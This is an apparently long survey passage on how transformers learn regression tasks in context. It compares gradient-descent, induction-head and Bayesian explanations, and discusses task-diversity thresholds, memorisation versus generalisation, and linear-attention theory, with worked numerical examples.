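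The objection applies even to the small regression problem. A standard normal prior predicts 0.80, but so does a prior that puts 91% on a slope of 1.5 and 9% on a slope of 0.5. The linear head's prediction of 0.99 is also the Bayesian answer for a normal prior with variance 1 and mean 3.95. On the earlier prompt with pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4), however, that prior predicts 1.03, whereas the head predicts 5.9. No normal prior gives both of the head's answers. A contrived enough prior could still match them, so the claim is informative only if researchers restrict the prior before they look at the predictions.

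One such commitment is to use the prior that generated the training data. Agarwal et al. and Dalal et al. did this, and the large errors on some tasks show that a model can fail the test. The method can't be used for language models, because the prior over tasks in web text is unknown.

The Bayesian account also has a weaker implication that doesn't require a known prior. If the examples are independent draws from a single hidden task, a model that infers the task must assign the same probability to a set of examples in any order. This property is called *exchangeability*. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence is distributed as a mixture of independent draws from some hidden source. In the film-review example, the probability that two glowing reviews get the labels "bad, good" is 0.26 × 0.35, and the probability of "good, bad" is 0.74 × 0.12. Both products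 are 0.09 when the factors are not rounded. A predictor that gave extra weight to the latest label would generally fail this check. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which means that forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction as a model extends its own sequence. Researchers have tested this property on large language models.

### Recovering a model's implied prior

Exchangeability also lets researchers estimate which prior a model uses. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, do this by letting the model continue a sequence with samples from its own predictions. They illustrate the method with a transformer trained on binary sequences that simulate flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. Given 32 flips with 5 ones, the model generates many long continuations. The distribution of the share of ones across the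 completed sequences estimates the model's posterior for the bias. The same procedure with an empty prompt estimates its prior. Both estimates closely matched the exact answers.

This method can distinguish hypotheses that give the same average prediction. Suppose a regression problem has two coefficients and the only example is $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 1$. Two different priors can both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), and therefore an average prediction of 0 for the query $(1, -1)$. But one predictive distribution may have a single peak at 0, while the other has one peak on each side of 0.

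Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to a transformer trained on eight regression tasks. The recovered prior concentrated on those eight tasks, and the recovered posterior for a prompt from one of them closely matched the exact calculation. For a prompt with a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior under a prior over the eight tasks nor the one under the wider Gaussian prior from which the eight were drawn. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model really follows neither on such prompts or its predictions are not exchangeable enough for the method to work. Similar checks on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, have so far been inconclusive because they need too many samples.

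## Where the three accounts agree and where they differ

The small regression prompt contains the pairs (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.6), with a query of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The earlier sections arrived at five different predictions for it:

| Method | Prediction | How it uses the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (a linear head) | 0.99 | Weights outputs by similarity of inputs, with a step size fixed in training |
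| Softmax kernel (a softmax head with $\omega = 1$) | 1.44 before scaling | Averages the outputs, giving more weight to the larger input |
| Exact copying (an induction head) | 1.0 | Uses only the example whose input equals the query |
| Bayesian inference, normal prior | 0.80 | Fits both examples and pulls the slope towards zero |
| Bayesian inference, two possible slopes | 0.54 | Decides which slope fits better |

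The gradient step and copying give almost the same prediction here, but only by coincidence. If the query were 3, the gradient step would predict 2.96, while exact copying would have nothing to copy.

The Bayesian rows give the best possible predictions under each prior, while the other rows show what a small mechanism can compute. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from model size and can disappear when the model has more layers.

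### Repeating the gradient step

From current coefficients $w_t$, a gradient step on the ridge regression objective is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \Big[ \sum_i (y_i - w_t \cdot x_i)\, x_i - \sigma^2 w_t \Big].$$

On the small prompt, the expression in brackets is $4.2 - 5.25\, w_t$. Starting from zero with the earlier step size of 1/4.25, successive steps give predictions of 0.99, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.80. Each step multiplies the difference from the Bayesian answer by about −0.24, so the predictions alternate above and below that answer as they approach it.

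A deep enough transformer can carry out this calculation. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one step of it on a single example, so stacking groups of layers gives more steps. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any precision and so predict almost as well as the Bayesian predictor. For softmax attention, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* obtains one gradient step per layer, but only in the limit of very long prompts, where the prior no longer matters.

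The step size still has to suit the prompt. With the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4), the same procedure predicts 5.9 after one step and −23 after two, while ridge regression predicts 0.99. A smaller step would prevent this divergence, but ordinary prompts would then need more steps.

These constructions don't show that training would find such weights. Theorists have made some progress on this with looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that the best weights for a looped linear transformer carry out several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the earlier paper's error bound was no better than that of a single step, and proves that the error can become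 arbitrarily small when the number of loops grows in proportion to $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

The best update can also differ from a standard gradient step. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-input linear transformer that applies one layer twice. With 15 or more examples in the prompt, the best weights rotate the gradient as well as rescale it.

### What trained networks do as they grow

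Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on regression prompts and compared their predictions with those of standard algorithms. Their best model for 8-dimensional inputs, which had 16 layers, closely matched least squares for almost any number of examples when the data had no noise. With fewer than eight examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions agreed with those of the smallest such vector. That vector is also the Bayesian choice under a normal prior centred on zero.

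They then added noise and varied both its variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the coefficients. The Bayesian answer is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This penalty also best described the network in every combination they tried.

Smaller networks behaved differently. On noiseless prompts, Akyürek and colleagues found the following pattern:

| Layers | Closest standard algorithm |
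|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The middle row looks Bayesian but isn't, because the best penalty is zero when there is no noise. Unfinished gradient descent could produce the same pattern. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$ from zero, it recovers a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta s)^t$ of the least-squares coefficient along a direction in which the squared inputs sum to $s$. Ridge regression recovers $s/(s + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Both fractions are small when $s$ is small, so a network with too few layers to finish gradient descent can resemble one that applies a prior.

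Networks also needed enough width to come close to ridge regression: a residual stream of about 16 dimensions for 8-dimensional inputs, and about 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The construction for exact ridge regression by Akyürek and colleagues needs a width that grows with $d^2$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so the trained networks probably used a method that needs less width.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

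Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which for ridge regression is the matrix $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I$. The iterative Newton method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ by repeating

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M .$$

On the small prompt, $S$ is 5.25. Starting from $M = 1/4.25$, the predictions are 0.99, 0.76 and 0.80, which match gradient descent after one, two and four steps. In general, when both methods start from the same step size, $k$ Newton updates give the same prediction as $2^k$ gradient steps, so ten updates match 1,024 steps.

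In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in speed to compare a transformer with Newton's method and gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the 20-dimensional problem of Garg and colleagues, and retrained only the final readout to get a prediction from each layer. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton updates and the number of gradient steps that gave the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton updates rose by about three per layer, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

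A harder test used inputs whose variance was 100 times greater in some directions than in others, with new directions for every prompt. No preconditioner learned in training can correct for this, because the right correction changes with each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer solved the problem about as well as 21 updates of Newton's method.

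Fu and colleagues also gave weights that compute one Newton update per layer, apart from eight extra layers at the start and end. The trained network cannot be using exactly this design, since each of its middle layers makes as much progress as three Newton updates. BFGS, another second-order method, matched the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues concluded only that the network approximates some second-order method.

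The two sides are closer than they first appeared. Von Oswald and colleagues had already described GD++, a variant of gradient descent in which each layer takes a gradient step and also shrinks the inputs, most strongly along the directions in which they vary most. This makes the next step more effective. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that GD++ converges at a second-order rate. A stack of linear-attention layers can therefore perform a kind of gradient descent and still be as fast as Newton's method.

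In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) read an algorithm directly from trained weights. They trained attention-only linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. One head per layer was enough, and after pruning, three numbers almost entirely described its weights. The resulting rule reproduced the activations at each layer with a mean squared difference of less than 0.0006. With a single output, the rule is the same as GD++, but they object to calling it gradient descent. They argue that the network never receives or outputs a coefficient vector and that the repeated rescaling is closer to Newton's method. The dispute is partly about names, since both sides accept the same formula.

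For standard transformers with softmax and feedforward layers, the evidence for a second-order method is weaker because it rests on comparing predictions. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) also found that the transformer at first improved faster than gradient descent, but going from 32 to 64 layers hardly helped. The squared error stopped near $10^{-8}$, about a million times the error gradient descent eventually reaches. They proved that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly, so a standard transformer may only approximate these algorithms.

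### Why matching predictions is not enough

Gradient descent, Newton's method and direct matrix inversion all give 0.80 on the small prompt if they run to completion. So does a method that starts with the prior and corrects its estimate after each example. An experiment that compares only final predictions on familiar data, however accurate, can show which function the network computes but not which of these methods it uses.

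Different mechanisms also appear in practice. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights with which a small transformer calculates the least-squares answer directly, and concludes that trained networks of the same size may reach it in other ways. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that a network trained with a penalty favoring zero weights does use such a direct calculation. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), an attention layer trained under the supervision of one algorithm can learn a different one.

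Akyürek and colleagues trained small probe networks to recover intermediate quantities from the transformer's activations. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ became recoverable around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12, which is the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. But a probe can find information that the transformer never uses, and several algorithms compute both quantities.

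### Tests that can separate the accounts

Researchers can test the accounts by changing the training tasks, the data given to a trained network, or the network's internal activations. Each kind of test can distinguish between the accounts only where they predict different results.

Suppose researchers retrain their models on tasks with only two slopes, 0.5 and 1.5. The Bayesian prediction on the small prompt falls from 0.80 to 0.54. A linear head that keeps the form of a gradient step can adjust only its step size. The best step size moves from 1/4.25 to 1/4.2, so the head's prediction barely changes, from 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the training tasks therefore distinguishes a predictor that stores tasks from one that applies a general rule.

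Testing a model on data that differ from its training data shows how far its learned rule extends. The single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues still matched a gradient step when the inputs were at a scale not seen in training. Larger softmax networks have done much worse. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with five coefficients and 20 examples, then made the target outputs ten times larger. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$. With gradient descent from zero, the squared error would rise by a factor of only 100, because predictions are proportional to the outputs in the prompt.

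The effect of changing the data depends on whether the inputs or the outputs change. Large inputs can make gradient descent diverge when its step size is fixed, as the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) showed. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a preconditioner learned on one input distribution can be harmful on another. A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs may therefore still be running the algorithm, but with the wrong settings. Larger outputs are a clearer test because they don't affect whether gradient descent converges.

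In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) ran this kind of test on straight lines with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1. They then drew both coefficients from wider ranges:

| Range of coefficients | Transformer's squared error |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 |
| −10 to 10 | 27 |

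Least squares solves all of these problems exactly. In the last row, always answering zero would give an error of about 44, so the transformer does only moderately better. When Naim and colleagues multiplied all the outputs in a prompt by the same factor, the network's predictions grew by less than that factor. The normalisation before the final readout is part of the cause, because it caps the size of any prediction. But a network trained without this normalisation failed in much the same way, and so did attention-only networks.

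These results are strong evidence against the idea that such networks run a general regression algorithm, but weaker evidence against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is limited to coefficients between −1 and 1 would also fail to follow larger ones, because it gives them zero probability. The results of Liu and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because a normal prior allows coefficients of any size and 20 noiseless examples determine all five. The failure is still consistent with the optimality argument, since prompts with such large outputs are extremely rare in training.

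The most direct test of a mechanism is to intervene inside the network. If a layer stores estimated coefficients and later layers use them, replacing those coefficients with another vector $w'$ should change the prediction for every query $x$ to $w' \cdot x$. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) altered attention keys inside trained linear-attention transformers and found that the network's inferences about the task by one layer controlled what the next layers gathered from the examples. A probe could not have established this, because it leaves the computation unchanged.

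### Four disputed questions

The accounts make different predictions on four questions about trained transformers. The table extends each of them beyond what its supporters have proved.

| Question | Single-head theory | Attention-only theory | Bayesian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models keep to the tasks they were trained on? | No, because one head has little room to store tasks | No, when the answer can be copied from the prompt | Yes, if the prior covers only those tasks |
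| Do feedforward layers and depth change the mechanism? | Depth mainly adds steps of the same algorithm | The two-layer induction circuit remains central | No prediction about the parts, only that better models come closer to the posterior predictive |
| Which mechanism do large language models use? | Something like gradient descent on the examples | Mostly induction heads | Any mechanism that infers the task |
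| Are the predictions coherent? | Only in part | Not necessarily | Yes |

Predictions are coherent if they could all come from a single prior. For independent examples, they must have the exchangeability and martingale properties introduced earlier. A linear head treats its examples as exchangeable because it adds them up, so their order doesn't matter.

But the head's forecasts can still drift as it extends a prompt with its own samples. On the small prompt, the head estimates a slope of 0.99. Suppose it draws a new input from the standard normal distribution and labels it using this slope plus noise. The new example adds 0.99 on average to the sum of 4.2, and dividing by the fixed 4.25 raises the expected estimate to 1.22. The Bayesian estimate would stay at 0.80 on average. The head's estimate would also stay at its original value, 0.99, on average if it used the best step size for three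 examples, 1/5.25. The drift therefore comes from using the head at a prompt length it was not trained for.

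## Whether models keep to the tasks they were trained on

A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the tasks in its training data can never learn a new one, however many examples the prompt contains. By the optimality argument, a transformer trained on a finite list of tasks should become such a predictor if training minimizes its loss. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction and found that it holds only when the list is short.

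### Regression with a limited list of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew $T$ coefficient vectors $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions and kept them fixed. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, with new inputs and noise of variance 0.25. A prompt had 16 examples, and the network predicted each output from the pairs before it. The main network had 8 layers with two heads each and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and it trained on 128 million prompts.

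Two predictors serve as reference points. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian answer when the prior covers only the $T$ training vectors:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j\, w_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i (y_i - w_j \cdot x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i (y_i - w_l \cdot x_i)^2\big)} .$$

The generalising predictor is the Bayesian answer for the normal distribution from which the vectors came, which is ridge regression:

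$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Even a long list of training tasks does little to make these two predictors agree. Under the normal prior, 15 examples supply about 21.6 bits of information about the coefficients on average, enough to tell some 3 million tasks apart. Identifying one of 32,768 training tasks takes only 15 bits, so the memorising predictor usually settles on one stored vector before the prompt ends, and that vector is wrong if the true one is new.

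The transformer's behavior depended on the number of training tasks:

| Training tasks | Predictions after standard training | Effect of more training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $2^6$ (64) | Match the memorising predictor | Closer to the memorising predictor |
| From there to $2^{14}$ (16,384) | In between | Closer to the memorising predictor |
| $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more | Close to ridge regression | Closer to ridge regression |

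In the middle range, the network already did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but worse on the training tasks, which were the only ones that counted towards its training loss.

The last column is more surprising, because more prompts from the same tasks ought to encourage memorisation. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per training step, the extra data encouraged memorisation only up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Beyond it, the extra data made the network a better general learner. The threshold was the same when they instead doubled the number of training steps. They infer that, with unlimited prompts per task, the change from memorising to general learning would become a sharp transition.

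One simpler explanation is that the network might just need longer to memorise a long list of tasks. To test this, they trained a smaller, 4-layer network for up to 2 million steps, and its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With few tasks, its predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away again. The number of training steps before this reversal grew roughly in proportion to $T^{0.47}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the reversal had not happened by the end of training.

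The network might also store the tasks imprecisely, which would spread its prior to nearby tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored vector with a small normal distribution, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than this smoothed prior. The transformer also doesn't seem to have a built-in bias toward ridge regression. When the training vectors came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression isn't optimal, the threshold was in the same place, and above it the network performed like one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks.

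### What moves the threshold

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the network's predictions less accurate. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. The main network has roughly eight times as many weights as the small one and a threshold about eight times as high, which suggests that networks memorise as many tasks as their capacity allows. But widening the main network further had no effect, so capacity cannot be the only factor.

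The threshold rose only moderately with the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of coefficient vectors grows exponentially. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension increased.

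### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title to mean that, above the threshold, the network is not Bayesian *with respect to its training distribution*, which gives probability $1/T$ to each listed vector and zero to all others. Its predictions are still close to optimal under the wider normal prior, for which ridge regression is the Bayesian method.

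Only the last premise of the optimality argument fails here, that training brings the network close to the lowest possible loss. The memorising predictor would reach that loss, but the network ends up near the posterior predictive for a different prior, the one that generated the list of training tasks. The training data alone do not explain this, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit regularisation in training is responsible.

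### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the result is Bayesian after all if the inference starts during training. They treat the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$ as two hypotheses. Training gradually shifts probability between them, and the network's output is the weighted average

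$$\pi M + (1 - \pi)\, G, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}},$$

where $\pi$ is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor. Its log odds after $N$ units of training are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \log 2 \,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The first term is the evidence from training. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would add this amount with every sequence, giving $N \Delta L$. Neural networks learn more slowly as training goes on, and their loss typically falls as a power of $N$, so the formula replaces $N$ with a smaller effective number of sequences, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

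The second term penalises complexity. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement the two predictors. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data with standard software and used the smallest file size as an estimate. The memorising predictor includes the whole list of tasks, so its size grows with $T$, while the generalising predictor's size stays the same.

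The three free parameters are $\alpha$, which sets how quickly the returns from training diminish, $\beta$, which sets how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$, which scales the evidence.

On the small regression prompt used earlier, the prior with two slopes predicts 0.54 and the normal prior predicts 0.80. With $\eta = -1$, the memorising predictor, which uses the two-slope prior, has a weight of 0.27, so the combined prediction is 0.73. If further training raises $\eta$ to 1, the weights swap and the combined prediction falls to 0.61.

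Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings:

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns: predict the next ball from an urn with unknown proportions | Infers which training urn the balls came from | Counts the balls so far and adds one to each type |
| Linear regression | Averages the training vectors by how well they fit | Ridge regression |
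| Classification: label a noisy item that also appeared earlier in the prompt | Recalls the labels of similar training items | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, fitted the formula's parameters on 80% of the combinations of task number and training time, and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and dimension. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions on average, matched 92% of their classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions for balls and urns. Networks with wider feedforward layers tended to have a smaller $\beta$, which is consistent with the finding that larger networks memorise more.

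The fit is impressive for three parameters, but the parameters are fitted separately for each combination. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to correct the complexity measure by hand in three classification conditions, multiplying the size of the generalising program by five. They tested the formula only on prompts from training tasks, so its predictions for new tasks are less certain.

### How long generalisation lasts

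The two terms of the formula explain why a network can learn to generalise and then lose the ability, a pattern that researchers call transient generalisation. Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor dominates. The evidence for the memorising predictor keeps growing, however, while the complexity penalty stays fixed. The two predictors have equal weight when

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

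Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the complexity penalty is 100 and $\Delta L$ is 0.1. Then $N^*$ is 1 million. If a longer list of tasks doubles the penalty and halves $\Delta L$, $N^*$ becomes 16 million. On this account, a task-diversity threshold could be the point where memorisation takes longer than the experimenters are willing to train.

Networks trained on balls and urns showed this faster-than-linear growth. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million steps with 512 to observe the return of memorisation on longer lists. In both cases it returned later than the formula predicted. These runs used a learning rate that decreased over time. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before reaching it, which the formula does not explain.

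Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. A network's regression predictions can be written as

$$G + s\,(M - G) + e,$$

where $s$ is the share of the memorising predictor and $e$ is error unrelated to either. The squared distance from ridge regression depends on both $s$ and $e$, so it can shrink because $e$ is falling even while $s$ is rising. They observed this pattern with 256 and 512 regression tasks. This weakens the argument for a permanent transition, since Raventós and colleagues relied on the distance from ridge regression. It does not show that memorisation always returns, because these runs ended before it did, and their lists were much shorter than those at the original threshold.

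Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing for the balls-and-urns problem without fitting any parameters. They describe it as documents on $T$ topics, each with its own probabilities for $V$ words. A Bayesian learner that starts without knowing the topics has an average excess loss, compared with the memorising predictor, of about

$$\frac{T\,(V - 1)}{2 \times \text{number of training tokens}} .$$

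With $T$ topics and a vocabulary of $V$ words, memorising the topics requires many more training tokens than the $TV$ probabilities that describe them. The generalising predictor is essentially a linear map from word counts to predictions, so it has only $V^2$ numbers to learn, however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, the linear map has 1,024 numbers and the topics have 16,384 probabilities, so the model learns to generalise first. A one-layer transformer trained on such documents first improved on both the training topics and new ones, then got worse on new ones as it specialised.

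In this theory, the data needed for memorisation grow in proportion to the number of tasks, more slowly than Wurgaft and colleagues found. The two results are not directly comparable, because Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size of a training corpus while Wurgaft and colleagues counted training steps on fresh sequences. Both imply that a sufficiently expressive and well-trained network would eventually memorise any finite list of tasks that it can distinguish. A real network may lack the capacity to do so. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a Markov-chain model and found signs of a second, higher threshold, above which they expect generalisation to last indefinitely.

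### A transition that can be calculated

For linear attention, theorists can calculate the effect of task diversity instead of fitting it to experimental results. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) trained a simplified linear head on regression prompts with $T$ different coefficient vectors in $d$ dimensions. They derived its error for large $d$, with the prompt length and $T$ growing in proportion to $d$ and the number of training prompts growing with $d^2$, as does the number of weights. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations matched the results.

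They measured generalisation by the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For long prompts, plenty of training data and no label noise, this gap is

$$1 - \frac{T}{d} \quad \text{if } T < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } T > d,$$

on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Noise makes the gap larger below $T = d$ but doesn't move the transition.

The formula follows from geometry. The $T$ training vectors span only $T$ of the $d$ possible directions, and nothing in training makes the head respond to the others. On average, a fraction $T/d$ of a new vector's squared length lies in the span of the training vectors, and the head misses the rest. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions the gap is 0.5, and with more than 100 tasks it disappears. The memorising predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to close the gap.

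The head thus learns which directions the training tasks occupy but can't store the individual tasks. As Cagnetta and Christensen point out, linear attention cannot reproduce the memorising predictor exactly, so this model does not show memorisation returning with more data. In 8 dimensions, its transition occurs at 8 tasks, whereas the transformer of Raventós and colleagues still behaved as a memorising predictor with 64 tasks.

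Lu and colleagues also trained a two-block transformer with softmax attention and feedforward layers. Its gap approached zero at somewhat fewer than $d$ tasks, and the curves for 20, 40 and 80 dimensions nearly coincided. One likely reason this result differs from that of Raventós and colleagues is the amount of data. Lu and colleagues trained their network repeatedly on $10 d^2$ prompts, or 4,000 in 20 dimensions, while Raventós and colleagues used about 2 million times $d^2$. With so few prompts per task, a network has little evidence for learning each task precisely.

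More diverse training can also make some learners less accurate on the tasks they were trained on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, with one that learns its features. In its tasks, each output is a nonlinear function of one linear combination of the inputs. Adding tasks improved the kernel learner on new tasks but made it less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner improved mainly on new tasks.

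### When training and test tasks differ

So far, the new tasks have come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, with different patterns of variation in training and testing. Let the matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariances of the two sets of coefficient vectors. The error on test tasks is then a part that does not depend on how the directions match, plus a misalignment term

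$$\frac1d \operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\, \mathcal{K}),$$

where the matrix $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the training tasks, the prompt length and the noise. It is small in directions where training tasks varied a lot and large where they varied little.

The inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ is a simple stand-in for $\mathcal{K}$. Suppose the training coefficients have variance 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the misalignment is 1. If they vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, it falls to 0.63. If they vary only in the second, with the same variance of 2, it rises to 2.5. The head can therefore do better on a narrow set of tasks in its strongest direction than on the full range it trained on.

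In this theory, adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks lie mostly in directions that were weak in training. When training tasks are few, concentrating them in the most important directions can work better than drawing them from the test distribution, because the head learns those directions well instead of learning all of them badly. This advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

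In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feedforward layers, the misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the difficulty of the test distributions. But the simple version with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ reached 0.96, so the experiment is stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the exact formula is correct. Letey and colleagues tested only regression tasks.

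### What the Bayesian account now assumes

The original Bayesian account, in which the training distribution is the prior, describes the network's behaviour well when the list of training tasks is short. With longer lists, the training distribution alone no longer determines the predictions, because the same tasks can produce a memorising or a generalising network depending on its size, the weight decay and the length of training. The Bayesian account therefore needs a theory of training to determine which prior a network will use.

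Wurgaft and colleagues offer a Bayesian account of in-context learning, but it relies mainly on two assumptions about neural networks, a preference for simple predictors and diminishing returns from data, neither of which follows from Bayes' rule. They accept this and argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Their account could still be refuted, because they fixed the two candidate predictors in advance and tested the formula on training conditions they had not used to fit it.

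The other two approaches also need correcting. A single linear head cannot store a list of tasks, but it is still limited to the directions its training tasks occupied. Wurgaft and colleagues' classification networks could learn to copy labels from the prompt and later rely on memorised labels instead, so a network that can copy labels will not necessarily keep doing so.

The weighted average of Wurgaft and colleagues also differs from Bayesian inference within a prompt. In their formula, training sets the weights, and the prompt cannot change them. A Bayesian learner unsure whether a task is on the list would also revise these weights as examples arrived. Suppose the two-slope prior and the normal prior start with equal weight, and the prompt contains the pairs (3, 2.4) and (4, 3.2), which fit a slope of 0.8 exactly. For a query of 1, the two priors predict 0.50 and 0.79, and fixed weights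 give 0.65. But the examples are about 13 times as probable under the normal prior, so a Bayesian learner would shift most of the weight to it and predict 0.77. Prompts from new tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues left for future work, could show whether a trained transformer keeps the weights fixed or revises them.

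## What feedforward layers and depth add

A linear-attention head can solve linear regression because the sum it computes from the prompt, $\sum_i y_i x_i$, points roughly towards the task's coefficients. When the outputs depend nonlinearly on the inputs, this sum contains only part of the information about the task, and for some tasks it contains none. Feedforward layers can supply the missing information. Extra layers also help, and they do more than repeat the same algorithm.

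### The part of a task that linear attention can learn

Suppose that the outputs follow $y = f(w \cdot x) + \varepsilon$, where the nonlinear function $f$ is the same in every prompt and only $w$ changes. As noted earlier, the best linear head still fits a *linear* model to such targets. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, worked out what this costs. In their setting, $g = w \cdot x$ is close to standard normal. The head can learn only the linear component of $f$, whose strength is

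$$a_1 = \mathbb{E}[\,g\, f(g)\,].$$

Everything else in $f$ acts as noise. The head's error is the same as on a linear task with signal variance $a_1^2$ and noise variance

$$\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[f(g)^2] - a_1^2 ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.

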